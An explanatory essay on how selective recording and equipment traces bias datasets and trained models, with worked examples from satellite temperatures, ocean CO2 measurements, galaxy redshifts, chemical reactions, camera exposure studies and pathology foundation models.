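An identity in Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the size of the error in a plain average. Take a population in which each member has a value y, and let R be 1 for a recorded member and 0 for the rest. The share recorded, f, is the average of R. The recorded mean is the average of R × y divided by f, so it differs from the true mean by the covariance of R and y, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Putting these together gives

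recorded mean − true mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between whether a value is recorded and the value itself, and σ is the standard deviation of the values. The identity is algebraic and holds for any way of gathering data, as long as the recorded values are correct.

Suppose there are a million ground temperatures with a standard deviation of 10 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), and a satellite records half of them. If ρ is −0.05, the error is −0.05 × 1 × 10, or −0.5 K. A correlation this small is easy to overlook, because the recorded temperatures average only 1 K colder than the unrecorded ones, while individual temperatures routinely differ by 10 K.

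The average of n random readings has a typical error of 10/√n K, or 0.5 K when n is 400. The half million records therefore estimate the mean about as well as 400 random ones. The table shows the results for other shares if ρ stays at −0.05.

| Share recorded | Records | Error of the mean | Random records that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | −5.0 K | 4 |
| 10% | 100,000 | −1.5 K | 44 |
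| 50% | 500,000 | −0.5 K | 400 |
| 90% | 900,000 | −0.17 K | 3,600 |
| 99% | 990,000 | −0.05 K | 38,000 |

More records help here only by covering a larger share of the population. If the population grew to ten million and the satellite still recorded half of it, the error would stay at −0.5 K and the five million records would still be equivalent to 400 random ones. Meng estimates that in a large survey of voters in the 2016 American presidential election, the correlation between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting a voting intention was about −0.005. That is a tenth the size of the correlation in the table, but it would still make answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, equivalent to roughly 400 random ones.

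Nobody can calculate ρ from the recorded data, because every recorded case has R = 1. Meng could estimate it only because the election later revealed the true vote. He suggests using values from similar past datasets to judge how large the error might be. This is sensible, but it depends on the past selection resembling the present one.

The identity also does not show why R and y are correlated. If an observer recorded the temperature every minute from 08:00 to 20:00 and never at night, ρ would be 0.9 because it is warmer by day. Whether a reading is missing depends only on the hour, which the observer knows. To find out whether the relation a model learns is wrong, as well as the average, one has to check whether R and y are still correlated among records with the same inputs.

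### Ground temperature under a clear sky

Many satellites measure land surface temperature from the infrared radiation the land gives off. Cloud blocks this radiation, so the archive contains only measurements taken under clear skies. Cloud covers a little over half the land at any time, so the share recorded is close to the 50% in the example.

Clouds also change the temperature of the ground beneath them. They shade it by day, so clear moments tend to be warmer than cloudy ones, and they slow its loss of heat at night, so clear moments then tend to be colder. Measurements from a satellite passing in the early afternoon would therefore usually have a positive ρ, and those from one passing at night a negative ρ. Averaging the two may cancel part of the error in the daily mean, but the opposite errors exaggerate the difference between day and night temperatures.

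Developers train models on these records to estimate the ground temperature on cloudy days from inputs such as the date, elevation, vegetation and air temperature. If cloud is not among the inputs, the missing temperatures are missing not at random, and the model learns how warm the ground is under a clear sky. Adding cloud as an input doesn't solve the problem, because every training example has the same value for it. The model's estimate for a cloudy day is then roughly the temperature the ground would have had without the cloud. Some users want that estimate, but someone studying heat stress in crops needs the real temperature.

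Microwave instruments can measure the error caused by using only clear moments, because microwaves pass through most clouds. The error is the average microwave temperature over clear moments minus the average over all moments. Both averages come from the same instrument, so the difference is due to the selection, not to a mismatch between sensors. The error varies with place and season, so a single correction for the whole globe would not work.

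This comparison is imperfect because microwave pixels are much coarser than infrared ones, and rain still disturbs microwave measurements. The infrared archive also contains some cloudy observations that the screening software missed. Cloud tops are usually colder than the ground, so these observations lower the recorded average, and by day they can hide part of the warm bias.

Newer products fill the gaps with temperatures calculated from the surface's energy balance, or use a neural network to sharpen the microwave images. The second approach needs care. If the network learns to sharpen by comparing microwave images with infrared ones, all its examples come from clear skies, so none show the fine pattern of temperature under cloud.

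### Carbon uptake from ships' measurements

The ocean absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit. *Recalculating the Surface Ocean CO2 Atlas (SOCAT) to a sea surface temperature* puts this uptake at 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year for 2015–2024, plus or minus 0.4. To estimate it, oceanographers need the partial pressure of carbon dioxide in surface water, a measure of how strongly the gas tends to escape. Where this pressure is lower than in the air above, the sea absorbs carbon dioxide, at a rate that also depends on wind speed.

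The latest release of SOCAT, the shared database of surface ocean CO2 measurements, contains 41.4 million measurements. *Sparse observations induce large biases in estimates of the global ocean CO2 sink* (Hauck, Nissen and colleagues, 2023) divides the ocean into squares one degree wide and time into months. The 33.7 million measurements in an earlier release cover about 2% of the resulting cells since 1990, and statistical models fill in the other 98%.

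Most measurements of carbon dioxide in surface seawater come from ships, which seldom go to the Southern Ocean in winter. Between 2000 and 2018, measurements covered 7.6% of grid cells north of 30°N, excluding the Arctic, but only 1.4% south of 30°S. In the far south, plankton lower the partial pressure of carbon dioxide in summer, while winter mixing raises it by bringing up carbon-rich deep water. The records there are therefore mostly from the season when the sea absorbs carbon dioxide most readily.

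Nobody knows exactly how much carbon the ocean takes up, so Hauck and colleagues used a simulated ocean. From the model's output, they kept only the cells where ships had taken measurements, and trained two gap-filling methods on them. One is a neural network that predicts partial pressure from temperature, salinity, chlorophyll, the depth of the mixed surface layer and the carbon dioxide in the air, after another algorithm has divided the ocean into provinces. The other, CarboScope, combines a regression with corrections wherever there are measurements. Hauck and colleagues then repeated the test with an imaginary network of 1,000 evenly spaced floats. The table gives the results in billions of tonnes of carbon a year.

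| | Simulated truth | Neural network, ships | Neural network, floats | CarboScope, ships | CarboScope, floats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global uptake, 2009–2018 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.39 |
| Global increase per decade, 2000–2018 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Southern Ocean increase per decade, 2000–2018 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Both methods overestimated the uptake with the ships' sampling, by 12% and 9%, and overestimated its growth by even more. In the Southern Ocean, the neural network's growth rate was more than double the true one. Evenly distributed sampling removed nearly all of the error in the trend, although the floats covered slightly fewer cells than the ships did in 2000–2018 (2.4% against 2.6%). The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the imaginary floats start in 1970, when there were few ship data, but the result is still strong evidence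 that where and when people measured mattered more than how much they measured.

Even with the floats, the neural network's estimate of global uptake was 9% too high, so part of that error comes from the method itself rather than from sampling. The experiment may understate the harm from avoiding storms, because its simulated records are monthly averages, whereas a real ship may have sampled only the calm days of a month.

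In ocean models, uptake grew by 0.41 billion tonnes per decade from 2000 to 2018, while methods based on measurements give an average of 0.69. If the errors in the simulation also applied to the real ocean, they would account for a third to a half of that gap.

Behncke, Ilyina and colleagues (2026), in *Improved air-sea CO2 flux estimates from sailboat measurements*, ran a similar test with the same kind of neural network but a different simulated ocean. The ships' sampling made the estimated partial pressure of CO2 in the Southern Ocean too high and the estimated uptake too low, the opposite of what Hauck and colleagues found. But the network again overestimated the trend. The direction of the error in the mean seems to depend on the simulated ocean, so I trust the finding about the trend more.

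Behncke and colleagues also tested a realistic remedy, putting instruments on racing yachts. The 161 days of data that yachts had already collected made almost no difference. Adding data from two more races around the world removed the average error in the Southern Ocean, but only because errors at different times cancelled out. The trend there was still as overestimated as before, and the estimates for 2005 to 2012 got worse.

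Other recent work on the real ocean mostly suggests that missing winter measurements make the uptake look too large. *The Southern Ocean carbon sink has been overestimated in the past three decades* attributes an overestimate of about 16%, and 29% since 2010, to measurements being sparser in winter than in summer. In *Substantially underestimated winter CO2 sources of the Southern Ocean*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied machine learning to data from a satellite whose laser lets it measure during the polar night. They concluded that earlier studies had underestimated the release of carbon dioxide south of 50°S by up to 40%.

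Robotic floats can measure through the winter, but they record acidity, and oceanographers calculate the partial pressure of CO2 from it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A systematic bias in float pH leads to overestimation of derived pCO2* that an error in the acidity readings makes the calculated pressure too high and the estimate of the Southern Ocean's uptake too low. Filling the winter gap with floats could therefore replace a selection bias with an instrument bias in the opposite direction.

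The ocean models are not a reliable standard for judging the measurements either. *Constraining the trend in the ocean CO2 sink during 2000–2022* finds that they underestimate the swings in uptake from decade to decade by about 38%, so some of the variation in the measurement-based estimates is probably real. *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget* treats both approaches as biased and estimates a correction for each. It cites several lines of evidence that the ocean models underestimate total uptake by about 10%. Correcting both seems right, since averaging the uncorrected estimates would give the right answer only if their errors happened to cancel.

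### Galaxies bright enough for a spectrum

The expansion of the universe stretches the light of distant galaxies. Astronomers describe this stretching by the redshift z, where light emitted at a wavelength of 400 nanometres arrives at 400 × (1 + z) nanometres. More distant galaxies have larger redshifts. To measure redshift reliably, astronomers spread a galaxy's light into a spectrum and find a known line. This requires a lot of light, so most galaxies in a large survey have only brightness measurements through a few colour filters. A model trained on the galaxies that have spectra uses these measurements to estimate the redshifts of the others, which are called photometric redshifts.

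The first of two selections happens when astronomers choose which galaxies to take spectra of. They mostly choose bright ones, because faint ones need very long exposures. Brightness is among the model's inputs, so this choice alone would not distort the relation the model learns for bright galaxies. But the model must extrapolate to faint galaxies, which tend to be more distant and make up most of the survey.

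The other selection happens after the telescope has taken the spectrum. Astronomers often measure a galaxy's redshift from an oxygen line at 373 nanometres. For an instrument that covers 360 to 1,000 nanometres, this line moves out of range at a redshift of about 1.7. The strongest hydrogen line, at 122 nanometres, does not come into range until about 2.0. A galaxy between those limits shows neither line, and astronomers often cannot determine its redshift. They call this range the redshift desert, and its limits vary with the instrument. Whether a galaxy enters the training set therefore depends on its redshift, even among galaxies of the same brightness and colour.

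Suppose a group of galaxies all look alike through the filters, but 70% have a redshift of 1.2 and 30% have a redshift of 1.8. Astronomers obtain a redshift for 90% of the nearer galaxies and 30% of the more distant ones. The distant galaxies then make up only 12.5% of the training set, and its average redshift is 1.28, compared with a true average of 1.38. A model trained on these galaxies would underestimate the group's average distance. Observing a hundred times as many galaxies with the same instrument would not correct this error, but a few infrared spectra, in which the oxygen line is still visible, could reveal it.

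Discarding doubtful redshifts is still good practice, because wrong labels would also do harm. The remedy is to keep a list of the objects without reliable redshifts, because their colours and brightnesses show where the training set is least trustworthy.

### Reactions that chemists choose to try

Clouds and the faintness of some galaxies limit what anyone can record, but in the laboratory people choose what to record. A randomised experiment can show what they miss because of those choices. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment on metal oxide crystals for *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. Chemists grow these crystals in hot water under pressure, using an amine, a nitrogen compound that influences the crystal's structure.

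A public database contained 5,010 of these crystal structures, made with 415 different amines. The 70 most popular amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures. To test whether the popular amines work better, Jia and colleagues selected 55 amines that were easy to buy, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare in the database or absent from it. They planned ten reactions for each amine, randomly varying the acidity and the amount of amine around values from the literature, and carried out 548 reactions.

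At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance. But the experiment does not support the idea that chemists had settled on the amines that work best, and habit is a more likely explanation for their choices.

Jia and colleagues then compared two training sets for models that predict whether a reaction will succeed. One had 467 reactions that people had chosen over three years, nearly all at a pH of 8. The other had 370 of the random reactions. Both included failures and covered the same 37 amines, so they differed mainly in the reaction conditions. The researchers tried several kinds of model on each set, kept the best, and tested it on 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines.

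The model trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on chosen ones. Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a rule that always predicted failure would have scored 63%. The larger difference was in finding the successes: the random-data model identified 85% of them and the chosen-data model 46%. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. In every case the chosen-data model predicted failure, and it was wrong 16 times. (These counts imply a gap in accuracy of about eight points, slightly less than the ten reported.)

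This test favours the random-data model, because the same random procedure produced both its training set and the test set. The test is fair for a chemist exploring new conditions, but the human-chosen reactions might be the better training set for one who intends to stay near pH 8. The study did not compare the models on that task.

In a follow-up experiment with less one-sided results, Jia and colleagues carried out 100 more reactions, each of which only one of the models had predicted would succeed. For two amines, each model had predicted successes that the other had not, and the chosen-data model did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12 out of 20. For six other amines, only the random-data model had predicted successes that the other had not, and each of the six produced at least one success. The chosen-data model's predictions of success were fairly reliable, but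 it missed many reactions that would have worked.

The chemists' choices in this comparison depended on acidity and quantity, which are inputs to the model, so the harm came mostly from poor coverage rather than selection on the outcome. Published reactions also have the more serious fault of selection on the outcome, because journals mostly print successes. *Rolling the dice again*, the researchers' look back at their study for the series *After the Paper*, notes that models trained almost entirely on successes cannot predict which conditions will fail. In the extreme case, if 40% of reactions succeed and the record contains only those, the model learns a success rate of 100% for every recipe. In a milder case, an experiment described in *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* found that leaving out failed attempts made models overconfident.

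### Places that people pay to photograph

Customers' choices similarly affect which places appear in the sharpest satellite pictures. Velazquez and colleagues point out that Sentinel-2 photographs the whole Earth every five days, whereas companies such as Maxar take sharper pictures, with pixels down to 30 centimetres, on demand. The places covered by an archive of these sharper pictures therefore depend partly on where people had a reason to look.

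*Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) examined the major optical satellite constellations and found fewer images of less developed and less populated places. This becomes selection on the outcome if a model estimates wealth or population from the images, because a place's chance of being in the archive depends on the quantity being predicted.

Coverage also depends on who supplies the images. Velazquez and colleagues note that New Zealand provides free aerial images with pixels as small as 10 centimetres, while elsewhere the cost of high-resolution images can keep people from using them. Anyone who trains a model on such images should therefore check which places the source covers.

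War could cause the same problem. Suppose shelling has damaged 5% of the districts in a country, and customers order pictures of 80% of the damaged districts but only 10% of the others. Damaged districts then make up 30% of the archive. A model trained on the archive to estimate damage would learn a base rate six times too high, and would report damage too often when a picture is ambiguous. Velazquez and colleagues expect biases to matter much less in satellite models than in language models. They may be right on average, but they state this as a belief. It is hard to accept for a model that helps decide where to send aid.

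### Gaps that depend only on recorded inputs

Uneven collection does not always spoil an estimate. If the chance of a record depends only on variables that the record includes, one can estimate the value separately for each combination of those variables and then combine the estimates in their true proportions:

true mean = sum over all x of (share of the population with x) × (mean of the records with x)

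Suppose the partial pressure in one part of the ocean averages 340 units in the summer half of the year and 380 in the winter half, so the true annual mean is 360. If ships make 80% of their measurements in summer, the plain average is 348, which is 12 units too low. Averaging each season separately and giving both equal weight gives 360. A flexible model that has the season as an input can learn both values without this correction, though weighting the records can help a simpler model.

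The correction requires some records for every season, and within each season the ships' choice of days must be unrelated to the partial pressure. If the ships go out in winter only on calm days, when the partial pressure averages 372, the plain average is 346.4 and the corrected one is 356, so the correction removes about 70% of the error. Recording wind speed as well would help further if the ships measured on at least a few windy days. If they measured on none, no reweighting could recover the missing values.

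Whether records are missing at random depends on what else people recorded. The same gap can harm a model that lacks wind speed as an input without harming one that includes it. This is a good reason to record the conditions of every measurement, including failed attempts.

Hauck and colleagues' simulated ocean shows that knowing why observations are missing may not be enough to correct for the gaps. The ships' routes could not depend on the simulated partial pressures, and the position and month of every record were known. In principle, someone with enough records in every region and season could have corrected for the uneven sampling. But the neural network had to infer the pressure from five environmental inputs, with records in only 1.4% of the Southern Ocean's cells. It overestimated the growth in uptake there by 130%.

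## What cameras, scanners and photographers leave in the images

The equipment and the person using it shape the images that reach a dataset, and this affects a trained model in two ways. If nearly everyone uses similar settings, the model has few examples of other settings to learn from. If the equipment leaves a recognisable pattern in the file, the model can learn that pattern along with the scene.

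### From the scene to the file

The direction of the light determines where shadows fall, and its colour differs between midday sun, street lamps and office lighting. The lens bends red and blue light by slightly different amounts, so edges away from the centre of a picture often have thin coloured fringes. Many lenses also darken the corners.

Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the sensor. Photographers control it with the aperture, the opening in the lens, and the shutter time t, in seconds. The f-number N describes the aperture, and a smaller number means a wider opening. Together they give the exposure value:

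EV = log₂(N²/t)

Each increase of one in exposure value, called a stop, halves the light. An f-number of 8 and a shutter time of 1/125 of a second give log₂(64 × 125), or 13.0. An f-number of 5.6 and 1/250 of a second give 12.9. The two pictures are almost equally bright, but anything that moves is more blurred in the first, and less of the scene is in focus in the second. A third setting, ISO, amplifies the sensor's signal. A high ISO brightens a dim picture but also makes its noise more visible.

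Most camera sensors measure only one colour at each point, because they sit behind a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, half of them green. Software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring points, which leaves a faint repeating pattern in the image. The points also differ slightly in sensitivity, enough for forensic investigators to match some photographs to an individual camera.

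The camera's software then adjusts the colours, reduces noise and sharpens edges in ways that differ between manufacturers. Most cameras save the result as a JPEG file. This format divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, strengths of 33 and 37 become 30 and 40. Stronger compression uses larger steps, so the gaps between the stored values reveal the amount of compression even when the difference is invisible.

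Developers usually resize pictures as well, since many networks need inputs of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 merges about nine pixels into one in each direction. Enlarging a 100-pixel thumbnail to the same size requires software to estimate more than half of the columns. The two resized images have the same dimensions but different fine texture.

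### A narrow range of exposures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, looked up the camera settings in 13 widely used image datasets totaling 1.3 billion images. Only 44.7 million of the files, or 3.3%, still contained the shutter time, f-number and ISO. These settings remained in 30% to 60% of files in datasets from sites such as Flickr and Wikipedia, but mostly in 1% to 6% of files in those from general web crawls, so the survey better reflects photographs from sites like Flickr and Wikipedia.

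The camera settings clustered around a few values, such as ISO 100, 200 and 400. In most datasets, between half and four fifths of the pictures came from cameras in automatic mode, and most showed well-lit rooms or outdoor scenes. Many of the pictures were also old. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to train and compare image classifiers, consists mostly of pictures from before 2009, and classifiers trained on it often failed to recognise modern phones.

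To test the effect of camera settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos took 37,558 photographs in a blacked-out room lit by two lamps. They arranged 100 scenes, ten for each of ten kinds of object such as cups, laptops and phones, and photographed each with hundreds of combinations of shutter time, aperture and ISO. The light was about as bright as an overcast day or as dim as twilight. They tested 52 models on the photographs: 23 classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture.

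Only two of the 23 classifiers did about as well on the SNAP photographs as on ImageNet. The others lost between 10 and 50 points of accuracy, partly because the test covers the whole range of exposures, including many photographs that are almost black or almost white, which photographers would normally delete. Within two stops of the best exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet scores. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the usual ImageNet test has 1,000 classes and SNAP has ten.

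The comparison between exposures is better evidence, because it uses the same objects throughout. Every classifier did worse on pictures that were too dark or too bright, and the drop was larger for the dark ones. Detectors were more sensitive to exposure than classifiers and did worst on pictures that were too bright. Most of their additional errors came from failing to recognise objects rather than drawing boxes in the wrong place. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that the detectors inherited this weakness from ImageNet, since most start from a network trained on it.

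Small changes of setting mattered too. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photographs of the same scene with equal exposure, which look nearly identical, and counted a group as unstable if the standard deviation of a model's score exceeded its mean. Even the five best classifiers were unstable on nearly 10% of the groups, and some of the others on more than 20%. These figures probably understate the problem. If each photograph scores 1 or 0 and a model is right on a share p of the group, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is

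√(p(1 − p))/p = √((1 − p)/p)

and this exceeds 1 only when p is below a half. A model that recognised the cup in six of ten nearly identical photographs would therefore count as stable.

Larger models trained on more pictures did better. All the classifiers that scored above 80% had at least 200 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and at least 400 million training images. One trained on two billion web pictures was still right more than 70% of the time on photographs with a thirty-second of the proper light. More data of the same kind leave a bias in place, but a larger web crawl also brings in more kinds of exposure. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that the settings were more varied in LAION, the collection that model trained on. Model size, number of pictures and variety increased together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

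They also asked 43 people to name or count the objects in 8,600 of the photographs. The people averaged 66%, and four of the 13 vision-language models matched or beat them, with the best at 77%. On well-exposed pictures, however, people reached 89% and the best model 80%. People's overall average was lower because they could see almost nothing in the darkest pictures, while a model receives the pixel values directly and can use differences too faint to see on a screen.

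Each picture appeared for only a fifth of a second, so the human scores are not an upper limit. With more time, people would presumably count five water bottles correctly almost every time. When choosing the type of object from a list, the four best models beat people's peak score of 98.3% on well-exposed pictures, so the models' remaining weakness was mostly in other tasks such as counting.

### Unfamiliar viewpoints and colours

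Photographers also tend to choose similar viewpoints. They usually photograph a chair upright, for example, and seldom on its back or in a bathroom. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues built a test set called ObjectNet from photographs of household objects in deliberately varied positions, viewpoints and rooms. Image classifiers of the time did far worse on it than on ImageNet. Kotseruba and Tsotsos later kept their objects in ordinary poses and on a plain background so that these known weaknesses wouldn't interfere with their test of camera settings.

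ObjectNet changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a particular error. *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance*, from York University, tests attributes separately by leaving out one colour, size, shape, rotation or resting position at a time from the training data. It considers a hypothetical machine that sorts LEGO bricks on a conveyor belt under a fixed camera.

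The study first estimates the errors by reasoning. A rotation within the picture causes no extra error, because developers can rotate the training pictures, but rotating them cannot show a side of the brick that the camera never saw. Depending on the viewpoint, one, two or three faces of a cube are visible, which gives 6 + 12 + 8 = 26 kinds of view. A given face appears in nine of them: once alone, four times with one neighbour and four times with two. Leaving that face out of training therefore affects 35% of the views.

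Many bricks resemble others closely enough for a network to predict the missing side, but the study counts 132 of about 1,130 shapes as too unusual for this. The study therefore estimates an error of at least 12% when training omits a resting position. This estimate is rough because it assumes the network would get all the unusual bricks wrong and all the others right.

The argument about colour is weaker. The study claims that a network could not recognise yellow bricks without training on any, because yellow is a primary colour that cannot be mixed from others. That is true of paint, but a camera records yellow as strong red and strong green. A network asked to sort by colour would probably still fail, but because it had never received an example labelled "yellow". For the same reason, it would probably fail on green if green were omitted, although the study expects it to recognise green.

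The practical experiment used about 4.3 million computer-generated pictures of 837 bricks in 21 colours, from 81 angles and in three resting positions. Three networks were trained on sets that left out some colours or positions, then tested on bricks with those colours or positions. They were also tested on a control set with the same gaps as the training set, so that a drop in performance between the two tests would point to the gaps rather than to ordinary overfitting. The study concludes that current classifiers cannot handle some gaps in viewpoint and physical appearance. It also reports that the networks did better when the missing angles fell between angles they had trained on than when they lay at the edge of the range.

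That last finding can help people plan a collection on a limited budget. If a drone can photograph a building from only a few heights, it makes sense to include the lowest and the highest. But the experiment used clean pictures of plastic bricks, so the pattern may not hold for people or trees.

### Patterns left by the equipment

An acquisition trace is a pattern left in the data by the instrument, its settings or later processing, rather than by the thing recorded. The coloured fringes from a lens are one example, and they caused trouble in a 2015 experiment by Doersch, Gupta and Efros. The researchers wanted a network to learn about objects without labels by working out how two patches of a photograph had been arranged. To place an ear above an eye, the network would have to learn something about faces.

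For some photographs, the network could do the task more easily by using the colour fringes, which change regularly from the centre of the lens outwards and so indicate where in the picture a patch came from. The researchers confirmed this by training a network to locate single patches, and it did surprisingly well on some of the images. They then altered the colours during training to remove this unintended clue, which the network's success at the original task would not have revealed.

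### Linear probes

Researchers can look for such traces inside a model that somebody else has trained. Many vision systems contain an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The rest of the system treats pictures with similar embeddings as similar.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these embeddings while the encoder itself stays fixed. To predict which company made the camera, for example, the probe calculates a score for each company k from the embedding z:

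score for k = wₖ · z + bₖ

For each company, the probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It picks the company with the highest score. Training changes only the weights wₖ and the constants bₖ. If the probe beats chance on new pictures, the embedding contains information about the camera. The probe has to be simple because a large network might do complicated processing of its own, so its success would be weaker evidence that other programs could readily pick up the same information.

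Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, processed ordinary pictures in randomly chosen ways, so that a picture's content did not reveal how it had been processed. They then applied linear probes to 47 encoders to predict the processing. The best probes identified the JPEG compression level, out of six, with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance. Sharpening and resizing were also easy to detect.

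Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects. Someone with a long lens may mostly photograph birds, so a probe could identify the lens from the bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little visible for the encoders to recognise objects. They also put each photographer's pictures in only the training set or only the test set. The probes had to identify the camera maker from nine options, so chance was 11%. On every encoder trained to match pictures with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, they scored above 20%, and on some above 30%.

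These scores are well above chance but far too low for reliable identification. The uncovered border could also contain a little information about the scene, such as whether it was a dim room or a bright sky. The compression results do not have this problem, because the researchers assigned the trace at random.

### When the trace agrees or conflicts with the content

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether compression affects object recognition. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the most common label among the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. For some encoders, accuracy changed considerably when compression was correlated with class. It fell when training pictures of the right class had different compression from the test picture and those of the wrong classes had the same compression as it. But when all the training pictures differed from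 the test picture in compression, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when they all matched it.

Suppose a classifier gives a test picture the class of the training picture whose embedding is nearest. The distance between two embeddings is 4 if the pictures are of the same class and 5 if they are not, plus 2 if their compression differs. If every training picture is compressed differently from the test picture, the distances are 6 and 7, and the classifier is still right. If only the training pictures of the right class are compressed differently, the distances are 6 and 5, and it is wrong. The usual robustness test degrades all the test pictures in the same way, so it would miss this error.

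The camera experiment used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder was nearly perfect when they came from the other type but fell below 85% when they came from the same type. Both types of camera captured the same scenes, so differences in subject matter can't explain the result.

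Encoders trained on captions were generally the most sensitive to these traces, and self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, were the least. Self-supervised training usually includes heavy random cropping and recolouring, which makes a network less likely to retain such details. Ramos and colleagues trained a caption-based encoder with and without these alterations and found weaker traces in the version trained with them. This supports the explanation, though they could not retrain the large commercial encoders to confirm it.

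### Telling datasets apart

If two datasets were random samples of the world's photographs, nobody could tell which one a picture came from. In 2011, Torralba and Efros tested this with a task called "Name That Dataset", and a simple classifier did surprisingly well. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger collections: YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. Their network correctly identified the collection for 84.7% of new pictures.

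As a control, they divided one collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. The network did no better than chance on new pictures, so the method does not find differences where there are none.

It is harder to say what the differences are. Liu and He tried to destroy low-level traces by adding noise, blurring the pictures or changing their colours, but accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that such traces were not the main explanation. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree, pointing out that the collections contain pictures of different original sizes. Resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels therefore leaves different textures, some of which may survive noise and blur.

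To test this, they gave three trained classifiers computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. Out of 1,000 textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the classifiers each assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Out of 1,000 at 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the classifiers assigned about half to CC. Original size clearly influences these classifiers when they have no other cues.

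Two further experiments are less convincing. Shrinking all pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging them again reduced accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, but this also removes real detail. Liu and He still reached 78.4% with pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, using a hundred times as many training pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained classifiers on only the detail that resizing removes, and these reached 88% to 89%, higher than classifiers trained on whole pictures. They attribute this to resizing alone, but the fine detail includes the outlines of objects, which would survive in these images.

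Finally, they clustered pictures into three groups by content, without using collection labels. They used embeddings from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that should be less sensitive to resizing. The table compares the result with others on the same three collections.

| Method | Right collection |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| 20 people, Liu and He | 45.4% |
| Grouping by content, Saleknia and Sabokrou | 47.0% |
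| Linear probe on the same embeddings, Saleknia and Sabokrou | 66.9% |
| Network with 7,000 parameters, Liu and He | 72.4% |
| Full-sized network, Liu and He | 84.7% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that most of the apparent bias in content disappears. But grouping separates pictures only by their largest differences, such as whether they show people or landscapes, and two collections can differ consistently in smaller ways. The linear probe scored 66.9% on the same embeddings, so they contain much more information about the collection than grouping revealed, though some of that information may still come from resizing.

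The networks probably use both the content of the images and simpler clues. People noticed real differences in content, such as the white backgrounds of product pictures in DataComp. But a network with 7,000 parameters is too small to capture much about a scene, so its 72.4% accuracy suggests that simple clues are enough to identify the source of many images. A high score on this test shows that two collections differ, but further experiments are needed to tell whether they differ in what people photographed or in how the files were processed.

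### Hospitals and scanners in pathology

In medicine, differences in how images are made can affect a diagnosis. Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain with dyes and increasingly scan into digital images. A pathology foundation model is an encoder trained on a very large number of these images. Other developers use the model to build tools for particular diseases. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory procedure among the reasons that images differ between hospitals.

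de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small image patches, covering five types of cancer and five sources of tissue. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same type of cancer divided by the number from the same source, summed over all patches. A value below 1 means that the source determines similarity more than the cancer does.

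Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The table shows four of the others, with the accuracy of linear probes for cancer type and source.

| Model | Cancer type | Source of tissue | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |

The index depends on how many cancer types and hospitals a dataset has. With ten cancer types and two hospitals, neighbours picked at random would give an index of about 0.2, because half would share a hospital and a tenth would share a cancer type. A value of 1 is a reasonable reference point here because there are five cancer types and five hospitals, but indices from datasets with different compositions are not comparable.

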